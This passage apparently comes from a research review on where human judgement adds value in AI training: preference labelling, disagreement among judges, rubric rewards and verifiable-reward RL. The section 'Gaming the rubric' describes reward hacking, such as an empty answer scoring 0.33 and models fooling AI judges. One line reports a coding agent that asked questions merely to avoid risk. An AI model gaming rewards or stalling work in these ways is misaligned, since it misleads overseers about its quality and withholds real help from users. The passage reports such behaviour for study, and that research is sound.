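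They collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, they built up about a million comparisons by running a loop eight times.

| Step | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Describe each comparison and draft a guideline for judging it | AI models, with people correcting the drafts for the comparisons they label |
| Label a reliable "gold" set | People, with search engines and AI assistants |
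| Find the reward model's errors on the gold set | A program |
| Retrieve similar comparisons from the unchecked pool | A program |
| Label the retrieved comparisons | Several AI models, which see similar human-labelled examples |
| Retrain the reward model | A program, using the AI labels |

In this loop, human labels mostly affect the reward model indirectly, by showing where it is wrong and by serving as worked examples for the AI judges.

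The number of similar comparisons to retrieve depends on how badly the reward model did. Let p be the probability it gives to the choice that the person made. If p is 0.5 or less, the program retrieves eight similar comparisons. Otherwise it retrieves

8 × (1 − p), rounded up to a whole number

That makes four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95. The program therefore collects the most new data around the reward model's errors, but it also collects a little around the cases the model gets right. This should help avoid the lopsided training data that Kaushik and colleagues found.

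The second stage needs no further human labels. It covers the tens of millions of remaining comparisons, whose recorded choices are often wrong. A comparison stays in if its recorded choice matches that of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, AI judges decide, again guided by human-labelled examples. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on the human-verified comparisons alone. Another filter keeps a comparison if its recorded choice matches this model's choice and that of either the AI judges or the best reward model. About 5 million comparisons passed this filter without any new labelling.

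After the two stages, 26 million comparisons remained. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 percent across seven benchmarks. The company's previous reward model, built on the same Llama model, averaged 69.1 percent, and the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 percent. Since Liu and colleagues used the standard Bradley-Terry loss, most of the improvement probably came from the data.

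### What the people contributed

The researchers tested the parts of the loop in the first round only, because testing them across all eight would have taken too long. They started with a reward model trained on a small, clean dataset, then added new comparisons and varied who checked them. The average score rose by 2.3 points when people did the checking, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when AI models did it alone. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples improved on AI labelling alone by 0.9 points, so a limited amount of human work made the AI labels more useful.

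A separate experiment varied the help that people received.

| What the human judges had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new comparisons (starting point) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus a description and a guideline for each comparison | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The groups of comparisons differed, and the researchers had found beforehand that this alone could change the final score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from bare human labels is therefore too small to mean much. This weakens the simple argument for human feedback, in which a person glances at two answers and picks one. The benefit was clear only when people had a standard to apply and could check facts and run code.

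The full procedure allowed people to consult AI models but not to rely on them entirely, so the 3.2 points came from people and tools together, which makes the human contribution harder to isolate. The experiment did not test AI judges using the same procedure and tools. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AI checking may have added so little because their AI judges were weak, and newer models might do better.

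In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons in the second stage did not raise the score above the starting model's. Checked comparisons kept raising the score, with the largest gains in the second stage. This supports careful human judgement but not necessarily a focus on hard cases. The second stage keeps every comparison on which the reward model already agrees with the recorded choice, so many of its comparisons must have been fairly easy. Much of the benefit may have come from removing wrong labels on a large scale, using human judgements as the reference.

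The Skywork researchers also used some of the 14 million comparisons that the filters had rejected. They reversed the recorded choice where people or AI judges had preferred the other answer, and adding these comparisons raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6. Gao, Li and colleagues did not select comparisons this way, and their reversals did not help.

All these scores measure how well a reward model judges answers. When the reward models picked the best of many answers to hard questions, including in maths and science, nearly all of them kept picking better answers as the number of candidates grew. That is encouraging for using them to train language models, although over-optimization could still make the results worse.

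### Sending each case to a person or a model

If AI labels are good enough for most comparisons, people need to see only the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find them without knowing the right answers. A language model labels every comparison, and a reward model trains on these labels. The reward model picks up the dominant patterns but can't fit every exception. For each comparison, the researchers then calculate

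the score of the answer the AI label prefers − the score of the answer it rejects

The developer keeps an AI label when the difference is large and positive, because the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the difference is strongly negative, the label contradicts the pattern and is probably wrong, so a program reverses it. People label the cases in between, starting with those where the reward model's scores contradict the AI label, but not strongly enough to justify an automatic reversal. The developer then trains the reward model on the corrected data and repeats the process.

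On two public datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries, the method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7 percent of the human work. Language models trained with DPO on the resulting data did better than models trained on the fully human-labelled data. Xu and colleagues credit their careful selection of data. The method may also have removed some of the mistakes in ordinary human labels.

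Xu and colleagues sent many difficult comparisons to people and kept the corrected labels, which is close to the experiment that research on such comparisons lacked. Their success suggests that paying people to label difficult comparisons can be worthwhile when the existing label is unreliable and a person can do better. It doesn't show that people would add much to comparisons they disagree about.

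The method can miss mistakes that the AI judge makes consistently. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, for example, the reward model will learn that preference as a pattern. The wrong labels will then look reliable, and no person will see them. Xu and colleagues have the user check a small sample of the most reliable-looking labels, but the sample is less than 0.1 percent of the data, so it can catch only widespread problems.

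*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing informative cases can make an AI judge's bias worse. Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer 10 percentage points too often for requests for advice and 10 points too rarely for programming questions. With 50 comparisons of each kind, the errors cancel out. If active learning picks 80 requests for advice and 20 programming questions, the judge favours longer answers by 6 points on average, and the reward model learns to favour them too.

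Their remedy is to choose comparisons that separate human preferences from the judge's bias. With a single preference and a single bias to estimate, the useful information in a set of labels is

A − C² / D

where A is the information the labels appear to carry about human preferences, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. Take two sets of comparisons, both with D = 5. If the first has A = 10 and C = 6, its useful information is 10 − 36/5 = 2.8. If the second has A = 8 and C = 1, it has 7.8. The first set looks more informative, but most of what it seems to reveal about people could equally be the judge's bias.

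Du and colleagues tested a full version of this method with 17 AI judges and human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They measured regret, which is how much a model loses by following the learned reward instead of the human one, and estimated it with a stand-in calculation rather than by training a new chatbot. Their method reduced average regret by 29.1 percent compared with a similar method that ignored the judge's bias when choosing comparisons. The method needs a good description of that bias, learned from earlier human labels, and a poor description can eliminate the advantage.

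The problem of deciding when to call in a person predates AI judges. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) traces it to 2018 work on "learning to defer", in which a system passes a case to an expert when that should improve the result. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) addresses the related problem of comparing models on a limited budget for human labels. Its method gives every comparison some chance of going to a person, with a lower chance for expensive ones. A developer collecting training data could likewise send people a few randomly chosen cases, which would reveal errors that the selection rule misses.

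Asking an expert about a case they can't solve also wastes their time. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do tasks on websites and let it ask a stronger model, GPT-4o, for help when it failed. GPT-4o could solve only 84 of the 125 tasks in one test. The system therefore recorded which of the small model's failed tasks GPT-4o had solved, and didn't ask for help when GPT-4o had failed on similar ones.

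Together with a method for training on only the most useful steps, this cut requests by 22.6 percent on average. Averaged over repeated runs, the number of the 125 tasks that the small model solved at the first attempt rose from 37.5 to 40.5 with DPO, but fell from 44.5 to 40.5 with a related training method. The teacher was a model, whose failures are easy to record. A developer would need many more expert hours to learn which problems a particular lawyer or mathematician can't solve, so it might be better to ask the experts directly.

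## What human judgement adds on ambiguous tasks

Experts can disagree about which of two answers is better. Premise 3 is that people's choices on ambiguous tasks are still consistent enough for a model to learn from. Whether that is true depends on why they disagree.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Suppose a manager gives a model a one-page account of a company's quarter and asks it to "improve this financial summary". The model writes two versions, and a judge picks one.

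A request may be underspecified. For example, one response might cut a page to five lines, which would suit a company's board, while another adds figures for each division, which would suit an analyst. A judge who picks the short version has guessed that the board will read it, so the model learns from the comparison which guess is common. It would be more useful to tell the judges who the reader is, or to reward the model for asking. However, one coding agent learned to ask questions just to avoid risk.

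Competent judges may also differ in taste. Suppose the manager has said that the summary is for the board, and both versions contain the same facts, one in bullet points and the other in prose. The comparison then records which format this judge prefers, and another judge may choose differently.

One version may also be wrong. If it states that the company's debt fell during the quarter and the other states that it rose, a judge needs an hour with the accounts to find out which is true. This task has a right answer, but it can look ambiguous in the data because judges who have no time to check will disagree. The model learns which claim is right if judges choose after that hour of checking, but only which claim sounds right if they choose in a minute.

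In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how often people disagree about which of two answers is better, and why. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each pair of answers. Excluding mild differences, the judges disagreed on 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the reasons, sometimes several for one pair. The table leaves out disputes about refusals and safety.

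| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified request was to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer was written as a server introducing itself, and the other showed a database prompt.

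Style caused more disagreement than errors did, but the requests were mostly ordinary chatbot requests. Expert work may well involve fewer disputes about format and more about facts. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the reasons for the disagreements, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The published version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it never saw many of these cases.

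People who disagree about the best answer may still agree about which answers are good enough. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. A pairwise comparison hides this agreement because it records one of two acceptable answers as the loser.

### What a reward model learns from a split vote

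Suppose a share p of the judges prefers answer A to answer B, and d is A's score minus B's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores fit the votes best when sigmoid(d) = p, which gives

d = log(p / (1 − p))

If the judges split 50-50, the learned difference is zero. A 70-30 split gives log(7/3), or about 0.85, and a 90-10 split gives 2.20.

Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the split. In the exact solution from which DPO is derived, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward between A and B, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model starts out producing A and B equally often and 70 percent of judges prefer A, then with β at 1 the trained model also produces A 70 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the 30 percent of people who prefer B will almost never see it.

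A difference of zero is also hard to interpret, because the judges may think the answers are equally good, or two groups may hold opposite preferences that cancel out. Suppose 90 percent of managers prefer the short financial summary, but only 10 percent of analysts do. With equal numbers of each, the pooled vote is 50-50 and the reward model learns a difference of zero. If its input included the judge's job, it could learn a difference of 2.2 for managers and −2.2 for analysts.

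Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but badly harms the poorer ones, because comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how much is at stake for them.

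Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an answer wins against each of the others. Suppose 60 managers rank a short summary first, the same summary with a chart second and a fully annotated one last, while 40 analysts rank the chart version first, the annotated one second and the short one last. The chart version then has the highest Borda count, 70% against 60% for the short one, even though most of the raters put the short one first.

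| Version | Share of votes against each of the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% and 60% | 0.60 |
| Short with a chart | 40% and 100% | 0.70 |
| Annotated | 40% and 0% | 0.20 |

The chart version gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of the judges prefer the short one. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on including the annotated version, which no judge ranks first. If the developer had left that version out, the short one would have won by 60 to 40. The developer's choice of which outputs to compare can therefore determine what the model learns. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that judges who understand the rule could exploit it too.

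The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them all. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise between prompts, so they only approximate the rule, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains.

Real reward models also tend to favour one answer too strongly when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority votes from HelpSteer2, where people rate answers from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when the judges agreed, and by 1.34 when they were sharply divided. Majority votes don't record how divided the judges were, but training on every individual vote didn't solve the problem either. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at telling pairs that divided the judges from pairs they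 agreed on.

### Which preferences improve with scale

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a much larger number of human choices would help. They paired higher-voted answers with lower-voted ones from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to get 15 million comparisons. They then trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured the loss on three kinds of test.

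| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot planted errors, or well-written answers that miss the point | Loss falls steadily at every model size |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in maths, code or science | Loss falls for the largest model, with mixed results at 7 billion parameters and no improvement at 1.5 billion |
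| Subjective | Predict which answer people or GPT-4 preferred | Loss soon levels off or rises at every model size |

By training on votes from many people, the larger models learned to recognise correct answers, an ability developers need when answers are hard to check. More votes did not make the models better at predicting people's tastes.

Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. With more training, their models relied less on length and formatting, features that the crowd voters and GPT-4 tend to reward. After the researchers adjusted for style, the largest model mostly did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on subjective tests, but more data still didn't help. The adjustment made little difference on HelpSteer2, where trained judges had followed guidelines, so style can't be the whole explanation.

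Early in training, the models picked the answer voters preferred 82 percent of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57 percent of the time when it was the shorter one. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same while the second kept rising. Much of the value of the extra comparisons was therefore in the exceptions to the simple rule that voters prefer the longer answer.

The StackExchange training did provide a better starting point for learning from a small, careful dataset. With about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons added, the largest model predicted human preferences with 66.7 percent accuracy, compared with 64.8 percent without the StackExchange training. Its accuracy at picking correct programs was 78.8 percent, compared with 70.5 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective tasks depends more on better ways to collect and model preferences than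 on additional data.

### An older meaning of "ambiguous"

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) found in *Dataset Cartography* that ambiguous examples help a model generalise. They called an example ambiguous if the probability the model gave to the correct label fluctuated a lot between passes through the training data, whether or not people disagreed about it. An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 (a standard deviation of 0.30) would count as ambiguous, while one that stayed at 0.1 would count as hard to learn.

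They tested this on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense. Each sentence has one recorded right answer.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| A random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| The most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17 percent of the examples did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones made training work again.

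On a dataset with several human labels per example, people tended to disagree about the examples whose recorded label the model gave a low probability. How much that probability fluctuated added little information about human disagreement. The result therefore supports training on examples a model is uncertain about, provided the label is right, which is closer to premise 2 than to premise 3.

### Turning expert judgement into a reward

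In the Skywork experiment, human judges gave a clear benefit only when they had a guideline to apply and tools to check facts. A rubric, unlike a comparison, records the judge's reasons. To write one, an expert first decides what the person asking needs, then turns that into criteria that an answer either meets or fails, and gives each criterion a weight. During training, the reward for each of the model's answers is the share of the total weight carried by the criteria it meets, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely.

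*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. A 65-kilogram patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units (milliequivalents), where 40 measures how severe the problem is. The reference answer recommends only about 150 units at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The table scores three invented answers on four of the rubric's seven criteria, slightly simplified.

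| Criterion | Weight | Calculates 780 and recommends all of it | Recommends 150 and explains why, with no calculation | Calculates 780, recommends 150 and explains why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
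| Reward | | 8/17 = 0.47 | 9/17 = 0.53 | 17/17 = 1 |

The average reward is 0.67, so training makes the complete answer more likely and the other two less likely. However, the answer that recommends five times the right dose scores nearly as well as the safe answer that omits the working, although a doctor comparing the two would readily choose the safe one.

A language model wrote this rubric from the reference answer, and an expert might have given the dose more weight. But experts also get weights wrong. For *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of experts which requirements were essential in 48 expert-written rubrics. Ten of the rubrics gave more weight to the less essential requirements.

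Whoever writes a rubric for an underspecified request has to interpret it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics. A rubric based only on the words "improve my Spanish" would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. The paper's rubric writers therefore first read several answers and restate what the user wants and why.

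If an answer takes a lot of work to check, an expert can check it once and write the result into a criterion, so the judge doesn't have to repeat the work. Taste is harder to write into criteria, because a criterion such as "uses bullet points" only turns one person's preference into a rule.

Experts can at least agree on many criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), specialists in finance and law wrote criteria weighted from −10 to 10, and expert agreement on whether the criteria were valid was 93.9 percent. Judging whether a criterion is valid is easier than judging which answer is best or whether the rubric leaves something out.

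### Results on work without automatic checks

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. They varied the information they gave the AI judge that rated the model's answers, then tested the trained models on 1,000 other conversations.

| What the judge had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
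| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics raised the score by about 11 points over unaided ratings, but a reference answer alone provided almost 8 of those points. The benchmark also favours rubric training, because it grades answers against the same kind of criteria. Removing the labels marking some criteria as more important did not lower the score, so exact weights may matter less than the bicarbonate example suggests.

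*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also finds that AI judges graded about as reliably with the official answer alone as with the full rubric. Much of what experts contribute may therefore be the right answer, which helps when an answer is hard to check but not when judges differ in taste.

Two papers from Surge AI report some of the largest gains from expert-written rubrics in 2026. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. They also report results for a larger model, GLM 4.6, trained on office tasks in a simulated company. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open model Kimi-K2.7 on 1,465 questions about professional documents with a median length of 27 pages.

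| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, criteria met on unseen prompts | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AdvancedIF (complex instructions) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| GLM 4.6, unseen tasks in the simulated company | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| GLM 4.6, Toolathlon (long tasks with software tools) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Kimi-K2.7, document questions with every criterion met | 11.0% | 24.5% |

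A model about 60 times the size of Qwen3-4B met 73.9 percent of the criteria on the unseen prompts without this training, hardly more than Qwen3-4B did with it. Kimi's 24.5 percent is the average of four test runs, which ranged from 23 to 27 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led that benchmark's public leaderboard in July 2026 with 30.7 percent.

The gains on outside tests are good evidence that the models learned more than the quirks of their own rubrics. However, the Qwen results come from a single training run, and Surge AI sells expert data. Neither paper reports training another copy of the model on model-written rubrics, so the results don't show that the experts were necessary. Other gains have been smaller. In *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined.

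Kimi's results on GDPval, a set of professional tasks that require finished files, are harder to interpret. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained the model in three rounds. In the first, it learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's written feedback on earlier attempts, which addressed specific criteria. Only the second and third rounds used rubric rewards. The average share of rubric points rose from 0.571 to 0.742 after the first round, fell to 0.703 after the second and reached 0.746 after the third. Almost all of the lasting gain in the average therefore came before the rubric rewards. The final figure also comes from only one of three test runs, because about 40 percent of the attempts in the other two ended after a single message.

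Part of the gain came from eliciting abilities the model already had. On one task about leases, the original model worked out every resident and date but never issued the command to write the file, so it scored zero. The number of tasks with no credit fell from 54 to 10 out of 220. GDPval also provides little evidence about underspecified requests, since its expert graders rated 89 percent of these tasks as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026).

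### Gaming the rubric

A model can learn to score well on a rubric without giving better answers, and sometimes the scoring formula itself makes this possible. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) awards points both for meeting requirements and for avoiding listed faults. If the requirements are worth 10 points and the faults 5, an empty answer avoids every fault and scores 5/15, or 0.33. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen prevent this by deducting points for faults and giving none for avoiding them.

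Errors can also come from the AI judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "Vacuous Credit", in which the judge gives a high score on a criterion even though the answer lacks the information or action it requires. On medical tasks, combining an adaptive rubric with explicit checks for the required information or action consistently gave better results than a fixed rubric.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues look for such weaknesses before training. For each criterion, its author edits an answer so that the correct verdict changes, then confirms that the AI judge's verdict changes too. One judge had counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the criterion's author had to define the term. This makes criteria clearer, but a model in training may still find untested ways to fool the judge.

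### What experts cannot put into words

A harder objection is that experts know more than they can write down. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that a rubric fixes its criteria in advance, while creative work can be good in ways its judge never anticipated. It also argues that nobody can reconstruct a judgement of a whole work by adding up scores for its parts.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns rubrics from the comments that experts make on drafts, so the experts don't have to write the criteria themselves. In five of six fields, the learned rubrics covered more of the important criteria than the initial versions, as scored by an AI judge, though they also included slightly more criteria that were inappropriate.

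*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a method for learning from experts' finished writing. One model learns to write rubrics that separate expert texts from a language model's texts, continuing until it finds no clear gap between them. The language model then trains on the rubrics. The paper reports large gains in academic writing, fiction and Wikipedia sections, but acknowledges that the rubrics do not yet fully capture expert quality.

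How the criteria are developed can affect a model's score more than reinforcement learning does. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model scored 0.863 on a writing benchmark with criteria developed inductively and 0.766 with criteria generated directly, while reinforcement learning added 0.047 in both cases. With the directly generated criteria, reinforcement learning lowered the score for academic and engineering writing from 0.78 to 0.74.

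These methods help with knowledge that experts show in their work but don't state. They don't settle whose taste the model should learn, and more detailed criteria may not help with that. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, essays by six writers scored within 0.04 of each other even under a rubric with 26 levels, though the essays may have been equally good.

Premise 3 is therefore strongest where an expert can settle what an underspecified request means or whether a hard-to-check answer is correct. On matters of taste, people's judgements can be consistent enough for a model to learn from, but only if the developer records who is judging and decides whose taste the model should follow.

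## Whether automatic checks, AI labels or easy examples can replace people

According to premise 4, no cheaper method gives the same gain as human judgement of hard and ambiguous tasks. A developer could save money by having a program check the answers, having another model judge them, or paying people to label only easy examples, which are quick to label and rarely disputed.

### Go without human games

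The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between people, but AlphaGo Zero skipped this step and started with random moves (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

The program's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries continuations and usually finds a stronger move than the network's first choice. The program plays games against itself this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the winner, so the next search starts from a better network.

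AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go by playing 4.9 million games over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The two programs also differed in design, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of human data. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, therefore trained a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours.

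Go has two advantages for training AI that most work, such as drafting contracts, lacks. A program can apply the rules to score every finished game without error. A program that plays itself also always has an opponent of its own strength, so nobody has to find tasks of the right difficulty.

### From Go to mathematics

Mathematics problems with known answers provide the first advantage but not the second. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

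On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), its average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 percent instead of 77.9, which is the figure DeepSeek first reported.)

People had still supplied the problems and most of the ways to check the answers. The longer technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists about 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by programs. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. A model wrote the test cases for some programming problems, and DeepSeek filtered those test cases using submissions already known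 to be right or wrong.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the key is hard questions, a reliable check and enough compute, rather than large-scale human annotation. This counts against paying people to compare outputs, but it supports paying them to find hard problems and write reliable checks. DeepSeek could take most of its problems from existing exams and contests, but a developer whose model already solves those needs new ones.

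R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a model imitated their rewriting, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then added fine-tuning on other kinds of tasks and more reinforcement learning, partly with reward models.

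| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Following exact instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Code editing (Aider-Polyglot) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| Chat, length-corrected win rate (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The additional stages hardly improved the maths and science scores, and lowered some of them, but they made a large difference to instruction following and chat. These stages mixed human and AI work, so the table can't show how much the people contributed, but it does show where automatic checks alone fell short.

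Even tasks suited to automatic checking need carefully written checks. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, point out that comprehensive rules take a long time to write and can reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as "120 minutes" instead of "2 hours".

### New ability or better aim

R1-Zero's gain on AIME was far larger than anything RLHF achieved on an exam, but it could still be elicitation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of this is

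1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training has the following effect on two problems.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to somebody who asks once, yet it solves fewer problems however often anybody asks.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before the training than after it. The original models could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that their trained versions could. The six reinforcement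 learning algorithms they compared gave similar results, so a poor choice of algorithm probably doesn't explain the pattern.

One objection is that the original models were guessing. When a maths answer is a single number, a model with hundreds of attempts may reach it through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and an AI judge found the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its original version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

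They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 10 percent of the time, and a quarter of the attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Sound attempts score on average 0.6 above this and unsound ones 0.2 below it, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely even though no one has marked the steps.

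Lucky guesses probably explain only part of Yue and colleagues' result. They read the original model's solutions to 25 school maths problems it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All had started from models that already reasoned at length. Yang divided each change in score into three parts:

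- finishing, which means answering before the token limit;
- reliability, which means being right more often once finished;
- reach, which means solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

The ability to solve new problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. When token limits were tight, 82 percent of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, only five (3.5 percent) still counted as such after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. Finishing within the limit is valuable to users, but a longer limit would have provided much of the same benefit.

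Other results show that training with checks can extend what a model solves. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write program specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7 percent of problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3 percent after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and failed on one that the earlier version solved. *AuXSpec* also cites a report that long training runs extend a model's range most where the starting model is weak. That might explain the difference, since pretrained models have seen much mathematics and presumably far fewer formal specifications.

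*The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise finds that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a model can solve. It suggests that such training is unlikely to give advanced reasoning to a model as weak as GPT-2 (2019).

### A few worked solutions

When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has nothing to reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a few worked solutions from a teacher. They gave each of five models (7 or 8 billion parameters) 256 attempts at each maths problem. For each model, they picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it never solved, and fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions before the reinforcement learning. They did this three times, with new problems each time.

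Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training with automatic scores lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. Training with a few dozen worked solutions raised the share by 9.8 points, even though there were many more automatic scores than solutions. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved a wider range of problems than the original model.

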